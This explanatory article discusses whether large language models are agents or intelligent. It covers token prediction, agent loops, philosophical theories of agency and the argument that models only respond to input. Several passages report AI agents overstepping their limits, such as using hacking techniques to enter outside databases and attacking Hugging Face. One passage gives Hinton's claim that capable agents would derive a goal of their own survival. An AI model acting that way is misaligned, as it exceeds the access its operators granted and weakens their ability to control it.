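# Are large language models agents? The dispute over agency, intelligence and the claim that they only respond to input

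## What a language model does, and what "agent" and "intelligent" mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns text that could plausibly follow it. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are built on these models. In recent years developers have also connected models to other software, which can open a web page, change a file or send an email in response to the text a model writes.

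People who agree on all of this still disagree about whether a language model is an agent, meaning a thing that acts. Those who say it isn't argue that it only produces output in response to input, and some of them add that one kind of worry about its safety is therefore misplaced. People also disagree about whether the model is intelligent. Much of the disagreement depends on which thing a speaker has in mind and how they define "agent".

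### How a model generates text

A model works on tokens, units of text that may be whole words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next:

p(xᵢ | x₁, x₂, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xᵢ₋₁ are all the tokens so far and xᵢ is a candidate for the next one. For example, after "To be or not to", a model might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

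To produce its output, the network turns each token into a list of numbers and refines these lists over many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens in proportion to their relevance. This lets a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". The details depend on the network's weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training.

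The model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token. A small program around it picks one token, usually by a random draw in which likelier tokens come up more often, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until it picks a marker for the end of the reply. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. Because of the random draw, the same prompt can lead to different replies.

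The prompt is all the text the model has when it starts to generate. In a chat, this includes more than the user's last message. *Reasoning, agents, and related LLM-using tools*, a University of Illinois course page, outlines a typical arrangement in which the software adds its own text around the user's question and sends all of it to the model. The software may then ask the model whether the reply contains hate speech or a guide to harming people, and show the user the reply only if the answer is no.

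A model's weights stay the same from one call to the next. The model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) points out that this doesn't change the weights. A chat assistant can take account of something the user wrote ten minutes ago because the software puts the earlier turns back into the prompt.

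Training sets the model's weights in stages. Pre-training adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token in text and code, often trillions of words of it. The resulting model continues text well but cannot reliably follow instructions. Chat training then trains the model further on selected pairs of prompts and responses to teach it the format of a conversation. Finally, reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely if they are rewarded, either because people ranked them above others or because a program verified them, such as the answer to a sum.

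After that last stage, "next-token prediction" is a slightly misleading name. The model still returns a probability for each token, but training has shifted these probabilities towards whatever earned reward, so they no longer estimate how a text from the internet would continue. Some people infer that a model can only predict tokens, and so cannot reason, because it was pre-trained to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". They argue that the objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does. This does not establish that models reason, but it means that anyone who denies it has to examine the trained model and cannot rely only on the first stage of its training.

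### The agent loop

A chat reply has no effect until somebody reads it. To let a model do more, developers put it inside an agent loop, which is software that runs the model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in its output, and feeds the results back as new input. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write this as an equation, "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and tracks the task's progress.

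Suppose a user asks such a system to find out why a program crashes and to repair it. The run might go as follows.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of each available tool with the format for requesting it, and the user's request.
2. The model generates text, part of which has the format of a tool call. In this case it is a request to run the program.
3. The harness recognises the format, checks that the system has permission, and runs the program. The model takes no part in this step.
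4. The harness adds the result to the prompt. Here that is an error message which points to line 40 of some file.
5. The model runs again on the longer prompt, and this time its text contains a request to open that file.
6. The cycle continues until the model writes a reply with no tool call in it, or until the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

Designs differ in detail. In the University of Illinois outline, the harness prompts the model at the start of every round to say whether the goal has been met. If the harness cannot parse an action, it prompts the model for smaller, more concrete steps. If that also fails, the harness stops and prompts the user for help.

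None of this changes the model, which still takes in text and returns probabilities on each call. But after the first round, most of the new input consists of the results of the model's own earlier requests, and the work can continue without anyone typing. The consequences of a tool call depend on the harness and its permissions. The same model can do little damage with read-only access to a single folder and a great deal with access to a company's email.

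### Which thing is "it"?

The "it" in "is it an agent?" could mean at least four things. One is the weights, a file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. Another is a single run, which is one computation on one prompt. A popular service performs many runs at the same time. A third is the character the text portrays, such as a polite assistant with a name and a steady manner. A fourth is the deployed system, which includes the model and its agent loop, tools, memory and permissions.

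A statement can be true of one of these and false of another. The weights retain nothing from yesterday's conversation, but a deployed system that keeps a file of notes may retain a good deal of it. Deployed systems also routinely delete files, which strictly speaking no model has ever done.

Philosophers have argued over what a user is talking to. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the options that David Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that serves it, "virtual instances" of the model spread over several machines, and "threads", which follow a single conversation from one machine to the next. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers chooses threads. He thinks the user is talking to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, which he calls a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon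 finds the question reasonably interesting but thinks it leads to a dead end.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, quoted in Keeling and Street's *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), denies that anything persists through the conversation, because every step is a separate processing event. A data centre in Vancouver may handle one message and a data centre in Virginia the next, with only the written record to connect them. Keeling and Street answer that two running copies of one model have identical dispositions, so a change of copy need not break the continuity. Their main reply is that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, where attributing beliefs and wishes to it predicts the conversation better than any description of the hardware does. They argue only that this view is plausible and leave open whether the theory of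 mind behind it is true.

The dispute matters a good deal for whether a chatbot can be a companion, but less for whether a system can do harm. Assessing harm usually means examining the deployed system, because it has the tools and permissions.

### Minimal agency and full agency

In computer science the word "agent" has an undemanding sense. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook of artificial intelligence defines an agent by its sensors, through which it perceives an environment, and its actuators, through which it acts on that environment. Russell, Norvig and Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides that Andrea Roli adapted from the book, count humans, robots and thermostats as agents alike. They describe an agent's behaviour by a function

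f : P* → A

where P* is the set of possible histories of percepts (everything the agent has sensed so far) and A is the set of actions. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. If the current square is dirty, it sucks. If square A is clean it moves right, and if square B is clean it moves left. That is a complete agent, and it needs no beliefs or wishes.

On this definition, turning input into output is no reason to deny that a language model is an agent, because f also maps inputs to outputs. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* includes speaking, displaying information and sending a command to a website in its list of actions, so producing text would count as acting, whether in a chat reply or a tool call.

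Other computer scientists have set the bar higher. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, describe a "weak notion of agency" with four properties:

- autonomy: the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with humans, through a language
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes
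- pro-activeness: it shows goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative.

A language model in a chat window is reactive and has a kind of social ability. Running it in an agent loop gives it some autonomy. Pro-activeness is harder to establish, because Wooldridge and Jennings explain it by saying that agents "do not simply act in response to their environment". Anyone who claims that a language model only responds to input is in effect denying that it is pro-active.

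Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger notion, in which researchers describe an agent in terms of its knowledge, beliefs, intentions and obligations. They did not expect the field to settle on one definition. They cite the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for researchers on agents in the same way that "what is intelligence?" is embarrassing for researchers on artificial intelligence. Definitions still vary thirty years later. Van Duijn and colleagues, for example, require an agent to use feedback from the world to change how it chooses its actions, which an ordinary thermostat does not do.

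Most of these definitions share the idea of minimal agency, which is the capacity to sense an environment and act on it to pursue an objective. The objective can come from any source.

Philosophers of action usually mean something more demanding by "agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard view to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). Both explain action in terms of intentional action and hold that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. If you turn on the light to see the room and alert a burglar you didn't know was there, the whole event is your action, including the part you did not intend, because you turned on the light intentionally. Your reason consists of a goal, to see the room, and a belief that the switch will light it.

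Davidson's account became the basis of a causal theory, which holds that an event is an intentional action if the agent's desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is there to exclude cases like one that Davidson describes. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His mental state has caused the movement he had in mind, but he has not performed an action.

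Full agency, in roughly the philosophical sense, is the capacity to act for reasons or goals of one's own. A vacuum cleaner lacks it. Whether a language model or a deployed system could have it depends on whether anything in or about the system counts as a belief or desire, and on whether a goal someone else set can be the system's own.

Philosophers who draw on biology also use "minimal agency" in another sense. The encyclopedia describes a 2009 proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues that ties minimal agency to how an organism maintains itself through metabolism. On that account, bacteria have agency and artificial systems do not, which is nearly the opposite of the view in computer science.

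Agency also comes in degrees between the minimal and the full sense. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, suggest seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree: representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations about the value of its options, deciding, planning and monitoring itself, learning from the outcome, and doing all this without outside control. Present AI agents have several of these to a greater degree than a thermostat does, but their goals come mostly from outside. For example, a passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, and the taxi chooses the sub-goals and the route.

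### Intelligence without agency, and the reverse

"Intelligent" is no better defined. Chai and Railton use it for a flexible capacity to solve many kinds of problems in many environments. Millière and Buckner borrow from cognitive science the distinction between performance, which is how well a system does on a task, and competence, which is the underlying ability. Good performance is fallible evidence of competence, since a system can succeed because the test questions were in its training data or because a superficial pattern happens to go with the right answers. Leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, so people who deny that the models are intelligent tend to be making a claim about competence.

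Intelligence and agency can come apart, in either direction. The examples in the table are Chai and Railton's.

| | No agency | At least minimal agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Little or no intelligence** | A grain of sand in a current | A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to anchor |
| **Intelligence** | AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins | A human being |

AlphaFold belongs in its cell only if skill at one very hard problem is enough for intelligence, which some would dispute. Chai and Railton also warn against reading too much into the separation between agency and intelligence. They think the two evolved together in nature, because acting and then noticing a surprising result is one of the main ways to learn. The table also leaves open whether a system is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be that system.

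Where a language model belongs in this table is disputed. Luciano Floridi's description, "agency without intelligence", would place it beside the larva, while those who call it a tool would place it, at best, beside AlphaFold. Chai and Railton deny agency to AlphaFold and to image classifiers because these take no actions beyond prediction and categorization. A model that only answers questions is a borderline case by this test. It only outputs predictions, but they are sentences addressed to somebody, which *Agents and Environments* would count as actions. The case for at least minimal agency is much easier to make when the same model runs in an agent loop with permission to change files, though it then applies to the deployed system.

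## The argument that a language model only produces output in response to input

The idea that a computer only does what people set it to do is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Elsewhere in the notes, she points out that people could use it to solve a problem nobody had worked out before, as long as they knew which operations it should carry out.

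Turing (1950) answered Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he proposed judging machines by whether they can pass for a person in typed conversation. He thought she had described the evidence available to her, which did not show what a machine could never do. One version of her objection is that a machine can't do anything new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work is more than "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Another version is that a machine can't take us by surprise, but Turing said machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume wrongly that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

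Turing expected critics to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. They may be right about the credit, but the surprise matters more for safety, because an unforeseen output can do harm regardless of who or what is considered its source.

### Who makes the argument now, and what they conclude

Plaat and colleagues use nearly the usual modern wording of the argument. They call models passive because models "provide output only in response to specific input", and contrast them with agents, which have some autonomy. They draw this contrast to explain why developers add tools and loops to models. They list safety, liability and security as open problems for assistants that act in the real world, and don't conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

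The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) drew a stronger conclusion in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He described AI as owned and controlled by people, like any other technology. He wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and called the idea that it might develop a motive to kill us a "superstitious handwave" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). His reason was that AI isn't alive, which is a different argument from its dependence on input, although the two often appear together. He was writing in June 2023, when most people knew language models only as chatbots.

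Tayyar Madabushi (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Bath, gives a more detailed version of the argument in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*. He reports research that attributes the models' unexpected abilities to in-context learning, combined with memory and skill with language. On this account, a model follows the examples and instructions in its prompt, and needs explicit instructions for all but the most obvious tasks. He infers that models lack autonomy and pose no existential threat, though he considers cheap, fluent fake news a grave threat to democracies.

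The journalist Eoin Higgins draws a different conclusion from the same premise. Higgins (2026) wrote *There are no “rogue” AI agents* in response to OpenAI's disclosure in September 2026 that its agents had got into outside databases. He holds that AI cannot think for itself or take independent actions, and concludes that the companies are responsible for what their systems do and that lawmakers should regulate them.

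Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A language model produces output only in response to input.
2. An agent does more than this: it starts things by itself, or acts on goals of its own.
3. So a language model is not an agent.
4. Only an agent can cause a certain kind of harm, namely serious damage that nobody asked for.
5. So a language model cannot cause that kind of harm, and concern about it is misplaced.

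Plaat and colleagues stop at step 3 and apply it only to a model on its own. Higgins also applies step 3 to agent loops, and then asks for more control over them. Andreessen and Tayyar Madabushi arrive at something like step 5. People rarely state step 4, but step 5 doesn't follow without it.

### Five claims inside the first premise

People use step 1 to make at least five different claims. Two arrangements of the same model are useful for testing them. In the first, a user types into a chat window and reads the reply. In the second, a program runs the model every thirty minutes. Each time, the program builds a prompt from a standing instruction, a file of notes and any new email. It then carries out any tool calls in the model's output and saves any notes the model wrote.

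*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, an unsigned manuscript under peer review, describes something like the second arrangement on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. People registered their agents and directed them to post, and a "heartbeat" function then prompted the agents from time to time. Within days the agents had generated over 120,000 posts.

| Claim | Chat window | Loop with a timer and notes |
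|---|---|---|
| It never starts by itself | True | True of the model, false of the deployed system |
| Nothing persists between calls | True of the model, though the software resends the conversation | False of the deployed system, which keeps its notes |
| It is a fixed mathematical function | True, apart from the random draw | True of the model, but the system's behaviour also depends on its notes and surroundings |
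| Its goals come from outside | Mostly true | Mostly true of the main goal, less so of the steps towards it |
| Text is not action | True in the sense that a reader has to act on it | False, because the harness carries out the requests |

The loop shows only that waiting for a user is a feature of chat software, which a developer can remove in a few lines of code. It doesn't show that the system is an agent. A timer is a simple way to make a system start by itself, and nobody thinks an alarm clock is an agent because it has one.

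How much follows from one input is a separate matter, and Turing had a comparison for it. Perhaps an idea put into a machine dies away, like the sound of a piano string after the hammer strikes it. Or perhaps the machine could resemble an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that fades. In a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. If each step leads on average to *k* further steps, one input leads to a total of

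1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

steps when k is below 1. With k = 0.5 the total is 2, and with k = 0.9 it is 10. When k reaches 1, the sum has no limit. In a chat window, a message leads to a reply and the process stops until the user writes again. In an agent loop, a run that ends in a tool call leads to another run, so a single instruction can lead to hundreds of them. Turing didn't present his comparison as a convincing argument, and it proves nothing about minds. But it does show that "in response to input" describes how a process begins and leaves open how far it goes.

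The claim about persistence is true of the weights, but it matters less than it seems to. A person with severe amnesia who relies on a diary can still carry out a plan over several weeks. Perrier (2025) argues that problems with identity, continuity and persistence count against the claim that systems built on language models are agents, but concludes that developers should measure these properties before, during and after deployment to limit the harm when they fail. For example, a system that forgets what it promised yesterday may be a poor candidate for agency and also dangerous to put in charge of a bank account.

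The third claim is at its plainest on the University of Illinois page, which simply calls a language model an algorithm. One can write the model as y = f(x, u), where x is the prompt, u stands for the random draws and y is the text that comes out. In an agent loop, each prompt depends on the round before:

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, yₜ, eₜ)

Here h is the harness and eₜ is whatever came back from the world in that round, such as an error message or a reply to an email. The function f never changes, but the fifth output depends on what the first four did to a file system or a person, which f alone does not determine. Even without a loop, a fixed function can be very hard to predict. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict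 its answer to a number they hadn't tried.

The claim about goals is harder to dismiss, because in both arrangements people supplied the purpose through training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, much as the passenger does for Chai and Railton's driverless taxi. But many steps can lead to a goal, and the person who set it may not have thought of most of them. As an extreme example, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it, and so will derive a goal of survival that nobody gave it. Hinton is predicting what such an agent would do, and the prediction needs evidence from actual systems. The episode that prompted the magazine's question is weak evidence,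 because the chatbot had instructions to pursue its task at all costs.

Higgins's own essay cites press reports that OpenAI's systems, instructed to collect fairly mundane data, turned to hacking techniques when they had trouble getting it from websites. Higgins explains this by saying that nobody had forbidden it. If he is right, the systems were given their goal but did not need an explicit instruction to take the damaging step. That would fit poorly with Tayyar Madabushi's February 2025 claim that models need clear instructions for complex tasks. The claim is empirical, so evidence from later systems can overturn it.

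Of the five claims, "text is not action" depends most on how the model is set up. CSET's *Multimodality, Tool Use, and Autonomous Agents*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that language models can control virtual interfaces and physical machines with fairly little adaptation. The model still produces only text, but a signed cheque is also text, and it moves money because a bank honours it. In the loop, the harness carries out what the model writes, usually without asking anyone. The claim is doubtful even in a chat window, where a reply can cause harm by persuading a reader to send money to a fraudster.

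### People also turn input into output

A more basic objection is that step 1 is true of everything. Any physical system has an internal state s, which changes with its input x and helps to determine its output y:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, xₜ)  and  yₜ = G(sₜ, xₜ)

Applying the first equation repeatedly shows that the output at any moment depends on the starting state and all the inputs since then, and also on chance if physics involves chance. This is true of people as well as thermostats, so if producing outputs from inputs and history ruled out agency, there would be no agents.

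In a related argument about people, Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. No list of rules tells a person what to do in every situation, but laws of nature may still govern what the person does. Only observation could find such laws, and Turing could think of no circumstances in which anyone could claim to have searched enough to rule them out.

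A model runs only when it is called, while a living brain is active all the time, even in sleep, and this might still be a relevant difference. But a program can call the model every few seconds, and it is hard to see why the length of the gaps between calls should decide whether a system acts.

A better reply is that people also turn inputs into outputs, but their speech relates differently to the situation. René Descartes argued in 1637 that one could build a machine that uttered words when something outside acted on its organs, but that it could not arrange words in different ways to give a fitting answer to whatever people said in its presence. Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, added in 1668 that a speaker with a mind can use words that have no fixed connection to the speaker's state or surroundings.

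The linguist Noam Chomsky took up the same thought in the twentieth century. What people say is usually appropriate to the situation, but the situation does not seem to determine it. Someone standing in front of a painting may name the painter, complain that the frame is crooked or ask about lunch. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had tried to explain speech as behaviour controlled by stimuli. Chomsky objected in 1959 that on Skinner's account we identify the stimulus only when we hear the response, so the account predicts nothing. He later said that a machine may be impelled, but not inclined, to act in a certain way.

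*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* applies this to language models by separating productivity from creativity. Productivity is the ability to make new structures from a given stock of elements. Creativity, in the manuscript's sense, is the use of that ability in ways that no identifiable stimulus determines, that are often new, and that still suit the situation. Language models have a great deal of productivity. The manuscript counts even an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős as productivity, because each run behind it was a response to an input. The stimulus is hard to find for people but easy to find for a model, which reliably gives output when it receives input and otherwise gives none. A model's answers suit the situation because people shaped and selected models to give such answers.

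The manuscript extends the argument to agent loops such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Some agents use several sources of data to anticipate what a user will want. The manuscript holds that their actions still trace back to inputs, even if after a delay, and that the same is true of Moltbook. It also considers whether a developer could break the link between input and action by giving an agent a random starting point. Creative behaviour must be both free of a stimulus and appropriate, and a random start would provide only the first.

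Critics can reply that human speech also has causes, but that they are too many and too tangled to trace, like the causes that move leaves in the wind. The manuscript answers that this assumes what the critics need to show. It adds that complexity does not explain why a person who could say endlessly many things so often says one that others find fitting. This fairly describes something nobody has explained, but it is weak evidence that no causal explanation exists, and the manuscript itself allows that scientists might find one.

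The argument also holds people and models to different standards. We can easily predict that a model will answer a prompt, but we can predict almost as easily that a stranger will answer if asked the time. Predicting the model's exact words requires the whole prompt, the weights and the random draws. Engineers can record all of these, but nobody can record the equivalent for a person. Part of the contrast may therefore come from our ability to inspect models more fully than people.

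The term "stimulus" also becomes less precise in a long agent loop. By the fortieth round, most of the prompt may consist of notes the model wrote and pages it requested. If all of this counts as the stimulus, an observer often can't tell which part mattered until after seeing the output. Chomsky made a similar complaint about Skinner's use of the term.

The argument is still right about where the activity comes from. However long a loop runs, somebody started it for a purpose of their own. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Transforming Agency*, drawing on theories that tie the mind to a living body. They argue that a language model doesn't generate its own goals and is not, or not fully, the source of its interaction with its environment. This is a serious reason to deny that language models have full agency, but it has little bearing on whether they can cause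 harm. *Transforming Agency* doesn't claim otherwise. It allows for widespread social and economic effects, and observes that a capacity tied to its inputs can be so useful precisely because it behaves mechanically.

### The same replies from a look-up table

People also use the input-output description to deny that language models are intelligent. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that shows how little this description settles. Suppose programmers store every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and prints the next sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and does the same. For an hour it would converse as well as a person. Block thought the machine clearly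 had no intelligence, and that any intelligence in the conversation was the programmers'.

Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if only two words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations of 1,000 words, or about 10³⁰¹, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block was attacking the definition of intelligence as just the ability to respond sensibly to whatever one hears, and a single possible counterexample refutes a definition, even if it is impractical.

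The example weakens an argument on each side of the dispute. An intelligent person and Block's machine could give the same replies to the same questions, so good replies do not prove intelligence. Describing a system as turning inputs into outputs does not count against it either, because that description also fits the person. The two differ in how they get from the question to the reply.

A language model is not Block's machine, because its weights are far too small to store every conversation it can take part in. It must compute its replies in some more compact way. Whether that way amounts to intelligence depends on what happens inside the network and how well the model handles problems unlike those in its training data.

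### From "no agent" to "no concern"

Step 4 of the argument, which people tend to leave out, is that only an agent can do serious damage that nobody asked for. A good test of this is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Hardly anyone would say a worm wants anything. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, describes the worm that caused the first large-scale security crisis on the internet. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, uploaded a small piece of code to a computer at MIT. It spread all too successfully through security flaws, infecting some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, within a day. Many of them collapsed under the load, and some institutions disconnected themselves for days.

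No single meaning of "agent" makes both step 3 and step 4 true of a deployed system. One could defend step 4 by calling the worm an agent, and in the minimal sense it may have been one, since it found computers it could reach and acted on them. But a language model in an agent loop is also an agent in that sense, so step 3 is false of the deployed system. If an agent has to act on goals of its own, step 3 may well be true, but then the worm is a counterexample to step 4.

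A more careful defender would limit the argument to one kind of harm. The worry about advanced AI is usually about a system that keeps going when people try to stop it and finds another way when they block the first. Morris's worm had only the methods he had written into it. This kind of harm does seem to require something that ordinary worms lack, which is goal-directedness, meaning behaviour that changes when the route to an outcome changes. But a system could have that even if a user had supplied its goal in full. Researchers can test whether a given system has it, and to what degree, without first deciding whether the goal is the system's own.

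Even if Tayyar Madabushi is right that a model can do nothing complicated without clear instructions, somebody can still give it clear instructions to do harm, as he accepts in the case of fake news. The possible harm depends on what the system can do and what it has access to, and its lack of autonomy doesn't limit either.

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, but they also warn against this kind of inference. They think the view that the main danger is people overrating the models leaves out the models' real capacities, which are both a risk and a possible benefit. If overrating were the main danger, correcting that mistake would remove most of the danger.

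A defender of step 4 could also say that the worm did have an agent behind it, Morris. That is true, and it matters for deciding whom to blame. But every AI system has people behind it in the same way, so step 4 would then give no reason to be less concerned. Higgins takes a similar position. He denies that the systems act independently, and he objects to the phrase "rogue agent" because it shifts responsibility from the company to its software. He thinks OpenAI could have told its agents not to enter private servers. Yet he does not treat a lack of agency as a reason to worry less, and he quotes an engineer, Ramy Rahman, who says that it is extremely difficult to give an AI system the right amount of privilege and that people are not catching the risks quickly enough. Azhar, writing about an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI repository Hugging Face in July 2026, holds that the risk exists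 whether or not the models have any agency, volition or consciousness.

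## Theories on which language models are not agents

People depend on input too, so dependence on input cannot show that a language model isn't an agent. A better case requires identifying something that agents have and showing that language models lack it. Philosophers and computer scientists have made at least four such cases since 2023. Depending on the theory, language models lack a need to keep themselves going, a history of their own, the ability to commit themselves, or a stable identity. All four theories require more than minimal agency, which even a thermostat has.

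### Autonomy: having something at stake

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde compared definitions of agency from robotics, software engineering, psychology and philosophy. The definitions had a common core, which was roughly that an agent does something by itself according to some goals or norms. Barandiaran and Almendros apply this work to language models. They set out three conditions that are each necessary for agency and together sufficient:

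- individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings
- normativity: the system could fall apart, so some things are good or bad for it, and it responds to the difference
- interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, more than they are.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the surrounding water. Sugar is good for it because sugar keeps the metabolism going, and the bacterium itself does the swimming. Asymmetry matters because a nurse's care can serve a hospital patient's goals without being the patient's action.

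Barandiaran and Almendros think a web of habits can sustain an identity, as metabolism does, and so can also meet the conditions. For example, a person who sees herself as a philosopher writes papers, and writing them helps her remain a philosopher. So the theory doesn't exclude machines just because they have no cells.

A language model fails the individuality condition because people build, run and maintain it, and its own activity leaves it unchanged. It is also hard to say what the individual would be, because the network is a set of operations on numbers and the hardware would run any other program just as well.

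The model fails the normativity condition because no outcome is good or bad for it. Engineers train it with a loss function, which measures how far its output is from a target they set. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find its own mistakes when somebody asks, but never notices them unprompted. This is weak evidence, because they also describe reasoning models that developers have built to plan and evaluate themselves. Their case depends more on the claim that a wrong answer has no bad consequences for the model.

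Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models only partly meet the asymmetry condition. A prompt sets the model going, but each output becomes part of the next input, so the model partly shapes what it responds to. They accept that an agent loop strengthens this effect, but deny that it makes the system an agent while the other two conditions remain unmet.

Barandiaran and Almendros propose calling a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks", instead of an agent. They distinguish an operation, which an observer can interpret as a means to an end, from an action, whose purpose belongs to whoever performs it. A person and a machine can both perform a task such as holding a conversation, but for the machine it is only an operation. Its output is "purpose-structured", because people wrote the training text for purposes that shaped it, and "purpose-bounded",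 because later training keeps the output within a range that people can recognise as purposeful. Such an automaton can take commands in ordinary language and write commands for itself, which is why it works in an agent loop. They therefore reverse Floridi's "agency without intelligence" and prefer to call language models collective intelligence without agency, since the intelligence comes from the many people who wrote the training text.

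Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, would object that self-maintenance is irrelevant. Suppose you read that it will rain, so you take an umbrella. For a functionalist, the inference from rain to umbrella is what matters, and a language model can make that inference too. It can't carry an umbrella, but it can tell you to take one, or send a signal that closes your car's sunroof. The model has never seen rain, but you also knew about this rain only from reading.

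Barandiaran and Almendros reply that a definition of agency based only on outputs is too broad, because not every output is an action. Such a definition can't distinguish reaching for a bicycle, which is something you do, from being pushed towards it by the wind, which happens to you. But a functionalist can make this distinction without mentioning self-maintenance by saying, much as Davidson did, that an intention caused the reaching and not the push. The main support for requiring self-maintenance is that every undisputed agent so far has been a living thing, which might reflect something about agency or only the examples we happen to have.

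In a related argument, Birhane and McGann (2024) conclude in *Large Models of What?* that language models are not linguistic agents in the way people are. Someone at a job interview manages tone, posture and turn-taking as well as words, and has something to lose. Language models, they argue, have no body, take no part in shared activity of this kind and have nothing at stake. This conclusion does not rule out agency of some other kind.

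### What is "up to" the system

In 2004, Floridi and Sanders defined an agent very broadly, as a system that initiates a change in its environment. They accepted that by this definition a person is no different from an earthquake. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), the philosopher Maud van Lier objected that "agent" then means no more than "cause". She prefers the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that agents are entities that things can be up to. A hungry animal has to eat, but it is up to the animal when it eats and which way it goes to find food.

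Van Lier uses Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability" for this kind of autonomy. People who know you well can roughly predict how you'll react to bad news, but not fully, because no one else has lived your life. A language model's output is also partly predictable, since it combines learned probabilities with a random draw. Van Lier doesn't think this settles whether the model has this autonomy, because what we find predictable might be the human behaviour it has learned to imitate. She also asks whether a model can choose not to respond, or decide anything without a prompt, but she doesn't reach a verdict.

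In the meantime, she describes a chatbot and its user as one collaborative agent, in which the user writes the prompts, judges the results and has the authority. That was a fair description of most chatbot use in 2023, but it fits less well when an agent loop runs for hours and nobody reads the intermediate steps.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, turn the idea into a test. They think three things influence what an agent does and which goals it forms: its accessible history (what the individual agent has learned and achieved and can draw on), its adaptive repertoire (the set of ways it can act, which it can extend), and its environment. They also require that the agent's actions and goals change all three.

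On this theory, an agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that wants food may learn from others to crack things open with a stone, and then start trying the stone on objects it has never seen another monkey open. A bacterium cannot form new goals in this way, because its reactions depend on what kind of organism it is and not on anything it has learned as an individual. Both theories conclude that language models are not agents, but their reasons lead to opposite conclusions about bacteria, which are Barandiaran and Almendros's standard example of an agent.

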